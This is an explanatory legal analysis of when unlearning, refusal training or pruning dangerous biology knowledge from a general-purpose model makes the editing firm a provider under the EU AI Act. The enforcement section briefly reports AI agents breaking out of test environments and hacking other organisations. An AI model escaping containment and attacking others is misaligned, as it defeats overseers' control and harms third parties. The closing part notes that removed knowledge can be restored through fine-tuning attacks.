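# When does removing knowledge from an AI model legally create a new model?

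## What removing knowledge involves and why provider status matters

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, is the European Union's main law on AI. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The duties for such a model fall on its provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Many companies instead modify a model that somebody else trained, and some of those changes remove knowledge. Lawmakers did not specify when a company that does this becomes a provider itself.

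In case A, a firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained file for others to use. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The firm removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, and offers the result in the EU under its own name. In case B, another firm does the same with a model of 400 billion parameters, which its developer also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both cases are invented.

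Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects the next, and researchers use the two words almost interchangeably. Tokens are the word fragments that software splits text into before a model processes it. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a far smaller set of examples.

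The sizes matter because the EU sorts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Case A's model therefore took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and case B's about 3.6 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how the EU's executive body interprets the Act, normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk, which puts it in a stricter class. Both models are therefore general-purpose, but only case B's is presumed to have systemic risk. Removing some biology knowledge does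 not change either classification, because each model can still write, translate and program, and its original training compute stays the same.

In both cases, the knowledge is removed because it is dangerous. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A firm that lets others download a model cannot monitor what they do with it, so it has reason to remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing it.

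Firms also remove knowledge to protect privacy. A model can reproduce personal details from its training data, EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, and retraining a large model for every request would be prohibitively expensive. Firms also remove copyrighted text that a model would otherwise repeat at length. The Commission's guidelines touch on this last use. Under them, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible for past actions, or where information about the training data is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify such gaps. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a firm that does not count as a provider under them may still face a privacy or copyright claim.

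### Changes to the weights and changes around them

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the model no longer shows chosen knowledge. Typically, a firm collects texts on the unwanted subject and a second set of ordinary texts. It then fine-tunes the model so that its answers on the unwanted subject get worse while its other answers stay about as good. Researchers disagree about how often this erases the knowledge rather than only making it harder to reach.

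Refusal training also uses fine-tuning, but the firm trains the model on dangerous requests paired with answers that decline to help. The model learns when to decline, but it may keep every fact it had. Pruning needs little or no training. The firm looks for the weights, or whole blocks of the network, that contribute most to the unwanted answers and deletes them or sets them to zero. All of these are safety edits, which are changes that aim to make a model less harmful. Each produces a new file of weights, and anyone who downloads that file gets the edited model.

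A firm can also restrict the model without changing the file. It can run a filter, a separate program (often a small AI model) that screens users' questions or the model's answers and blocks those about dangerous biology. Or it can write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every user's message. These measures work only while the firm runs the model on computers it controls, because a user who has the weights can run them with no filter and a different prompt.

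In a middle case, a developer keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. It is then unclear whether the model was modified by the customer, who chose the examples, or by the developer, whose machines did the training. The European Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment and mentions control over the weights as a factor that may be important. In cases A and B, the editing firm holds the weights, so this doubt does not arise.

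### Models, systems and providers

The distinction between the weights and what surrounds them roughly matches one in the AI Act. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are essential parts of AI systems but not systems in themselves (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A chatbot is a system because it combines a model with an interface, and usually with filters and a system prompt.

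So a firm that only adds a filter to someone else's model has most likely built a system without changing the model. It may have duties as the provider of that system. For example, since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to ensure that users are told they are dealing with AI. The heavier rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The firm in case A will also have duties as a system provider if it offers its edited model as a chatbot, in addition to any duties it has as the provider of a *model*.

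The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a person or body that places a general-purpose model on the market under its own name or trademark, after developing the model itself or having somebody else develop it. Giving the model away for nothing counts as well as selling it. Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity.

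The firm in case A uses its own name and acts commercially, but it is much less clear whether it "develops" a model. If the edited model is a new model, the firm has developed it and is the first to make it available. If it is still the old model, the original developer did both. Whether the firm is a provider therefore depends on whether the edit creates a new model, and the Act contains no rule for deciding that. Recital 97 states only that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models".

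The European Commission's guidelines partly fill the gap. Under them, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider, and not acting for it, who changes a general-purpose model) becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines' wording does not obviously exclude changes that make a model safer. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, changes its capabilities and perhaps its systemic risk.

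Delivering the model another way would not help the firm much. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company uploads it to a public repository, sells access through a programming interface, copies it onto a customer's machines or builds it into a mobile app. Even purely internal use can count if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The location of the firm's headquarters does not matter either.

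A firm can become a model's provider without changing any of its weights. This happens if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, but the firm builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway. A firm in the position of case A should check for such an exclusion before it considers its edit.

### What a provider must do

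The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, lists the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

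These duties are narrower for a modifier. The documentation need only cover the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary need only cover the data used for it. In case A, that data would include the texts on dangerous biology that the firm used to remove the knowledge, so the firm would have to publicly describe, at least in general terms, the kind of material it wanted the model to lose.

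Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer the authorities. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

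artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* applies only to models with systemic risk, and so to case B. Their providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk.

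The firm in case B would have difficulty arguing that its model should leave the class because it is now safer than the original. In the guidelines, the European Commission rejects the argument that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk because its provider has mitigated the risk. The firm could still argue that the model's capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models, but removing knowledge of one branch of biology does little to show that.

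Releasing the model as free and open source lifts some of the firm's duties in case A. Anyone must be free to use, change and pass on the model, and the weights must be public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. If the original model came with terms of that kind and they also bind modified versions, the firm probably cannot claim the exemption. Offering the model only on the firm's own platform, with paid access or advertising, also rules out the exemption because it counts as charging for the model. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on seriously dangerous uses.

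The table shows what each firm would owe if it counted as the provider of its edited model.

| Duty | Case A, paid access | Case A, free and open-source | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
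| EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification of the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Provider status would therefore require the firm in case A to complete some paperwork about its own edit. The firm in case B would have to run an ongoing safety programme for the model, even though it did not carry out the original training and may know little about it.

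Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from 2025, or by other adequate means. Formal technical standards would give firmer protection, because a provider that met them would be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

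### Where enforcement stands

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, testing models, ordering providers to reduce risks, and restricting or recalling models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For any firm with a turnover below EUR 500 million, the ceiling is EUR 15 million, which could exceed a small editing firm's annual revenue. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can bring a fine by itself.

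According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve.

The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, just three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models fall under the rules and drafted their documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe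 and Asia received requests. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* adds that the subjects included security and copyright.

The most prominent case since then concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Both companies trained the models themselves, so a decision in this case would not change the position of modifiers.

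A dispute about a modifier could begin with a simple complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build systems on a model complain about its provider. If a company bought case A's edited model and received no documentation, it could complain through this channel, and the Commission would first have to decide whether the editing firm is a provider at all. The Commission's guidelines would shape that decision, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

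### Four tests for a new model

Under the Commission's one-third test, a modifier normally becomes a provider when its change uses more than a third of the original training compute. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues instead treat a modified model as new when it behaves differently enough from the original. Under an added-risk test, a modifier takes on duties only if its change makes the model more dangerous. Under a foreseen-change test, a modifier avoids those duties if the original provider planned for the change and assessed it in advance. The Act already uses this idea for high-risk AI systems.

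## The Commission's compute test for modifiers

Recital 97 contains no test for when a modified model becomes a new one. The European Commission provided one in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines, which it published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The test combines a general standard in words with a threshold in FLOP. Removing knowledge in a way that uses little compute falls far below the threshold but might still meet the standard.

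### The standard and the threshold

Under the Commission's general standard, a modifier becomes a provider only when it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission regards fine-tuning as just one way of modifying a model, so the same standard applies to a firm that prunes weights as to one that trains them.

The standard in these paragraphs does not distinguish a model that has gained an ability from one that has lost it, or a model that has become more dangerous from one that has become safer. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* describes modifiers as companies that typically specialise a model for a sector or function. The Commission may well have had such companies in mind. If so, firms that remove abilities fall under the standard only because its wording is broad.

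As an "indicative criterion" of a significant change, the Commission uses the one-third test, which compares the compute of the edit with that of the original training. Both firms can apply it with the rule of thumb for training compute, which the guidelines' annex gives as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training Case A's model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so its threshold is 2.4 × 10^23. Training Case B's model took 3.6 × 10^25, so its threshold is 1.2 × 10^25.

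An edit normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so P cancels out when a firm divides the compute of its edit by that of the original training:

C(edit) / C(original) ≈ D(edit) / D(original)

The comparison then depends only on the amount of training data. To exceed the threshold, each firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion. If each firm instead used 100 million tokens, counting repetitions, the edit would take 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP in case A and 2.4 × 10^20 in case B. Either firm could run its edit 50,000 times without exceeding the threshold.

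Case A's threshold is more than twice the 10^23 FLOP line for general-purpose models, and case B's is above the 10^25 FLOP line for systemic-risk models. By the time either firm crossed its threshold, it would have used enough compute to train a model of the same legal class from scratch.

The rule of thumb works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and both invented models are dense. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overstates their compute if P is the total number of parameters. If case B's model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would have taken about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Act would not presume systemic risk.

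### When the firm does not know the original figure

Developers do not always publish their training compute, so the European Commission sets a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot reasonably know the figure and cannot estimate it. This threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| | Case A | Case B |
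| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| One-third threshold (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Tokens needed to reach it | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Fallback threshold (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Tokens needed to reach it | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

When the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, the test is about seven times stricter in case A and nearly four times stricter in case B. The difference can be much larger for a model just below the systemic-risk line. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has the same fallback threshold as case A, but a third of its actual training compute is about 90 times higher. The fallback is more lenient only for unusual models, such as one that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk even though its training took well under 10^25 FLOP.

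Modifiers therefore have a reason to estimate the figure if they can. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. If the developer has also published the number of tokens, as in both cases here, the firm only has to multiply. If the developer has published how long it used its chips, the firm can use the annex's other formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed actually used. In one of the annex's examples, a developer had disclosed 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

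The Commission accepts a 30% error margin in such estimates. In case A, this puts the threshold between 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^23, which would matter only to a firm whose edit used close to that much compute.

A firm that can't find any of these numbers may have no right to them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must document the computational resources they used for the authorities. It also lists what providers must tell companies that build on the model, which includes the architecture, the parameters, and the type and origin of the training data, but not compute. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to give those companies any of the listed information.

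### Why the threshold depends on the original model

The European Commission chose compute largely because it is convenient. It thought a precise list of capabilities was not feasible and wanted conditions that many firms could check easily. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission concedes that this number is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could use. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid test that includes compute as only one part.

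The Commission expects a change of this size to alter a model significantly, and it justifies each group of modifiers' duties on that basis. The change may matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model, so the modifier should document it. The modifier will probably have used a lot of data, so it should have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission expects the modified one to present a significantly different risk, which the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The modifier should therefore take on the duties in Article 55.

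The threshold is a fraction, not a fixed number, because the same edit takes more compute on a larger model. Case B's model has 50 times as many parameters as case A's, so training it on the same texts takes 50 times as much compute. A fixed threshold could therefore make the firm in case B a provider but not the firm in case A, even if both made the same edit.

The Commission first proposed a fixed threshold in a consultation it opened in April 2025. The consultation contained no actual draft, only what Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes as a "Preliminary Approach". According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*, a modifier would have counted as a provider if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. This was a third of the compute at which the Commission then planned to presume that a model was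 general-purpose. The same figure would have applied to changes by the original provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

The firm would have reached that threshold after about 60 billion tokens in case A and after only 1.3 billion in case B. An edit that used 2 billion tokens would have crossed it in case B but stayed far below it in case A.

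In the final text, the Commission raised the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP. It explained that some of its reference examples had been research models from academic groups and other non-commercial developers, which did not represent the models the Act should cover. It also made the modifier's threshold relative to the original model, keeping fixed figures only in the fallback. Together, the two changes raised the modifier's threshold 80-fold in case A and 4,000-fold in case B.

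The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines since July 2025. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still offered the July 2025 documents in late August 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. But its summary gives the 2025 threshold for general-purpose models, so the dates are probably mistakes. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings require it, and may then amend or withdraw them.

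### What counts as training compute

The European Commission defines training compute differently for models with and without systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, such as the one in case A, it counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The purpose of the update does not matter, so a training step that makes the model worse at virology counts the same as one that makes it better.

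Pruning is harder to classify. A firm may run the model many times to find the weights that contribute most to unwanted answers, and then set them to zero. Setting them to zero takes almost no computation, but it is debatable whether the search "directly" contributes to the update. For most firms this will not matter, because the total compute is very small whether or not the search counts.

For a model with systemic risk, such as case B's, the Commission counts cumulative training compute. It takes this idea from recital 111, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as the original training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

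This definition fits removal badly, because the firm in case B intends to reduce a capability. The compute for its edit probably still counts, because the Commission adds that providers should include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and unlearning consists of such updates. Part of a typical unlearning run also trains the model on ordinary texts to preserve its other abilities, which arguably supports its capabilities. But the Commission mentions parameter updates as a particular instance of compute that contributes to capabilities. A firm whose removal used an exceptional amount of compute could try to argue that its updates make no such contribution. If the definition were read literally, the edit in case B would count as zero FLOP, however long the firm trained, and the one-third test could never make the firm a provider.

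The two definitions also treat data differently. Suppose each firm has an AI model write 100 practice texts, trains on the best 10 and keeps all 100 private. The firm in case B must count the compute used to generate all 100 texts, while the firm in case A counts only the compute used for training.

Even in case B, the firm can leave out some large uses of compute. Evaluations and adversarial testing do not count, although a careful firm will repeat them many times to check whether the knowledge is gone. Work that helps only through what staff learn from it does not count either, so a firm that tries 30 versions of an edit and releases the last can probably ignore the other 29. The Commission also excludes the training of auxiliary models and, in distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), the training of the parent model. But a firm cannot lower its total by calculating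 with less precise numbers, because all operations count equally.

The Commission does not explain whether a firm must add up the compute from successive edits, or which model is the "original" when one firm edits a version that another firm has already edited. A removal using 100 million tokens is far below the threshold either way, but the answers could matter to a company that keeps retraining the same model for years.

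### A rule or an indication?

If the one-third test is a strict rule, both firms only need to do the arithmetic, but if it is just an indication, they also have to consider whether their edits meet the general standard.

The wording of the guidelines suggests that the compute threshold for modifiers is an indication rather than a fixed rule. The European Commission also calls its threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models an "indicative criterion", and it allows exceptions to that threshold in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a capable and versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can be. The Commission also writes that it will always have to assess cases individually.

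The Commission chose this threshold because it expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, but it does not claim that smaller modifications never do. Exceeding the threshold is therefore fairly good evidence of a significant change, while staying below it is much weaker evidence that the model has not changed significantly.

The Commission is more categorical in its *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning will not bring provider duties. Its policy page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* contrasts "significant modifications" with minor changes but gives no figure for telling them apart. The Commission's answers for its AI Act Service Desk, like the guidelines themselves, put the significant change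 first and treat the compute figure as an indication of it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives a significant change as the trigger and says that fine-tuning may cause one.

Parts of the guidelines do read like a rule. The Commission includes an explicit exception in its test for classifying general-purpose models but none in its test for modifiers. It also says that few modifications may currently meet the compute criterion and predicts that more modifiers will become providers as they use more compute, as though nothing else could make them providers.

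None of these texts binds the Court of Justice, and the *General FAQ* itself contains the caveat about individual assessment, so the words "specifically when" have little legal force. They may matter more in practice, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has told developers plainly that small changes will not make them providers. It would be awkward for the Commission to then fine a small firm that had relied on this. But if a customer complained about missing documentation, staying below the one-third compute threshold would not necessarily settle the matter.

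### Could a cheap removal meet the general standard?

Generality is the easiest part of the standard to rule out, because each model can still do almost everything it could do before the edit. If a far more drastic removal left a model competent at only a narrow set of tasks, it would no longer be a general-purpose model, and the editing firm could not be the provider of one.

Unless the Commission has designated case A's model, the model has no systemic risk, as the Act defines it, for the edit to change. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Case A's model is far below the compute threshold at which the Act presumes such capabilities, though its knowledge of virology may be dangerous in the ordinary sense.

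The firm in case A therefore has to consider how much capability the model lost. The European Commission does not specify how large a loss is significant, or whether to measure it across all tasks or within one subject. Removing one branch of biology causes a small loss when averaged across all tasks, but the loss on questions about viruses may be almost total. A company building laboratory software on the model would need to know about that loss, and the Commission justifies the documentation duties by the needs of such companies. However, a removal that takes little compute also uses little data, so the Commission's reason for the copyright duties hardly applies.

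Case B is harder. If the removal works, it could considerably reduce the risk of biological incidents, which is literally a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission also refers to a "significantly different" risk, not a higher one, when it explains the one-third test.

The best argument against treating the firm as a provider comes from the same passage. The Commission worries about changes in risk that the original provider could not have foreseen when it assessed the model. If the only change is that the model has become less dangerous, the original assessment already covers a more dangerous version. But the firm would first need to show that nothing else changed. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's learned refusals in areas unrelated to the training texts, and then nobody has assessed the resulting model.

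On the wording alone, a removal that uses little compute could make the firm in case B a provider, and a court could conceivably reach the same result in case A. The Commission is unlikely to pursue case A, since it would gain only some documentation of a small edit. The firm in case B has more at stake and would be wise to contact the AI Office before it releases the model.

### What follows from crossing the line

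A firm that meets the compute test becomes a provider only if it also places the edited model on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

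Firms that meet both conditions have the narrower duties of modifiers. Under recital 109, these duties should be limited to the modification, for example by adding information about the changes and any new training data to the existing documentation. The European Commission applies this limit to the duties in Article 53, whether or not the open-source exemption applies.

The Commission applies no such limit to Article 55. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then fulfil Article 55 in full and notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it arrived at it. The cumulative figure includes the compute that went into the original weights, so case B's edited model stays above 10^25 FLOP even if the edit itself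 took almost no compute.

Recital 109 refers generally to the obligations of general-purpose model providers, so the firm could argue that its Article 55 duties should also be limited to its edit. It is hard to see how that would work, because the firm has to test the whole edited model to evaluate how a removal affects risk.

The one-third test also applies only if someone other than the original provider made the change. It is unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. If the developer does, the edited version remains part of the original model's lifecycle. If the customer does, it may not know how much compute its own job or the original training used, and might then have to use the stricter fallback threshold. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according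 to the AI Office's answers on modified models, responsibility may depend on operational control as well as the extent of the change.

Who counts as the modifier can also depend on contracts. If the firm in case A paid a specialist to remove the knowledge and then sold the result under its own name, the firm would be the provider, if anyone was. If the original developer hired the specialist instead, the specialist would be acting on the developer's behalf and would not be a downstream modifier.

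The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modification falls below the compute threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that it is not always clear whether the burden falls on the original provider, the modifier or both, and suggests ways to settle this by contract. That is useful when a company licenses a model directly from its developer, but in case A the firm simply downloaded the weights, and the developer may not know that the edited version exists.

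## What the original provider must do after removing knowledge

If the developers of the two original models remove the biology knowledge themselves, using the same texts and method as the firms in cases A and B, neither creates a new model. Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main training run that builds general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model after that, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether or not the model is already on the market.

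The rule sets no limit on how much further training the original provider can do. Case B's developer could train its model on another 15 trillion tokens, three times the amount that would make an outsider a provider, and it would still count as the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) interprets the final text the same way and notes that the compute threshold applies only to downstream actors.

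The European Commission interprets the word "model" broadly because developers compress their models, merge the weights of several versions and train one version on the outputs of another, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission also needs a concept of a model's lifecycle because, under recitals 114 and 115, providers of models with systemic risk should assess and protect them throughout their life.

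A developer that doubts whether fine-tuning erases knowledge could instead retrain the model from scratch without the biology texts, which is the most thorough way to remove knowledge. It is also the method most likely to produce a new model, because a new large pre-training run would presumably start a new lifecycle. In case B, the developer would then have to notify the Commission again and complete a full risk assessment before release.

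Distillation is harder to classify. A developer could train a network from scratch on the outputs of its edited model, hoping that the removed knowledge does not carry over. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the line between models, which suggests that the result may still be the same model. But distillation over trillions of tokens could also fit the description of a large pre-training run.

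### Why outsiders get a different rule

In its paragraphs on the lifecycle, the European Commission says only that "different considerations apply" when another actor modifies the model. The best reason for the difference is that the original provider is already responsible for the model. It must keep the documentation current, apply its copyright policy and keep assessing systemic risks if the model has any. If its own edit counted as a new model, the provider would mostly repeat paperwork. When another actor edits the model, nobody clearly has these duties for the edited version unless that actor becomes a provider.

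That reason would support giving every outsider at least a small duty, yet the Commission expects few modifiers to become providers. If case B's original developer does the removal with 100 million tokens, it has to consider whether to repeat its risk assessment. An outside firm doing the same removal would fall far short of the one-third test and would probably have no duties as a model provider. Only an outsider can create a "new model" by editing an old one, but for small edits the original provider has more work to do.

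The Commission's point about foresight also supports the difference, since an original provider can plan and test its own changes but not an outsider's. This argument is convincing for a modification that uses a third of the original compute, but less so for a small removal, because a developer that publishes its weights can expect people to fine-tune them.

The original provider also has the training data, the earlier test results and usually a version of the model without safety training, while an outsider may have only the weights. This would be a reason to examine an outsider's edit more closely than the provider's, but below the compute threshold the outsider's edit receives less scrutiny.

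### What a change sets off under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Case A's developer therefore needs only the transparency and copyright chapters.

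Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the Act, but the European Commission says its enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Providers that do not sign may receive more requests for information, including about changes they have made to their models, such as unlearning.

Under Measure 1.1 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories update their model documentation when relevant information in it changes, including for "updated versions of the same model". They keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter does not define a relevant change, but a removal that leaves a model unable to answer questions about viruses should qualify if the documentation still describes the old behaviour.

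Measure 1.2 requires signatories to give companies that build on the model its current documentation and, on request, any further information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A maker of laboratory software could ask case A's developer which virology questions the edited model can still handle. It is less clear whether the developer has to warn existing customers who have not asked. Neither measure applies to case A's developer if it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

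Case B's developer also has to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation.

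A developer that successfully removes dangerous knowledge probably does not have to update its report, because the removal strengthens the justification. The measure's examples of grounds for an update do include a material change in the model's capabilities, such as through further post-training (training after the main run), and this example is not limited to gains. But the examples only illustrate the general condition that the justification has weakened, so that condition should probably prevail. A cautious developer would update the report anyway, because the fine-tuning may have weakened refusals on other subjects. The developer may also have switched off a filter because it now relies on the removal, in which case the old justification no longer matches the product.

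When a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the changed version. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one (with model evaluations, among other things), and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again. The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After removing knowledge, for example, it might keep most of its work on manipulation but would have to run the biology tests again.

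The updated report needs a changelog with a version number and a date. It must describe the versions on the market, explain how their risks and mitigations differ, and compare their scores. Under Measure 7.7, the developer must give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it internally. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report.

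Some duties apply even if the removal does not undermine the justification. Under Measure 1.2, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models. A developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed since the last one, which it can no longer claim after an unlearning run.

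The AI Office should often know about a removal beforehand, because Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe in general terms the techniques it intends to use on the model over the next six months, and any new safety mitigations it plans.

### Testing whether the removal works

Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter does not list unlearning among its examples of safety mitigations. The nearest example is fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests or give unhelpful answers, though the list also allows for "other emerging safety mitigations". Recital (f) is closer to unlearning, because in it signatories recognise the value of targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

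Any mitigation must be robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, and the measure lists fine-tuning attacks as one example of what a mitigation should withstand. This is demanding in case B, where anyone can download the weights and train them further. Under Appendix 3, the developer's evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. The evaluators would have to try to bring the removed knowledge back, not just check that the edited model fails some questions about viruses. In some experiments, bringing the knowledge back has taken little effort.

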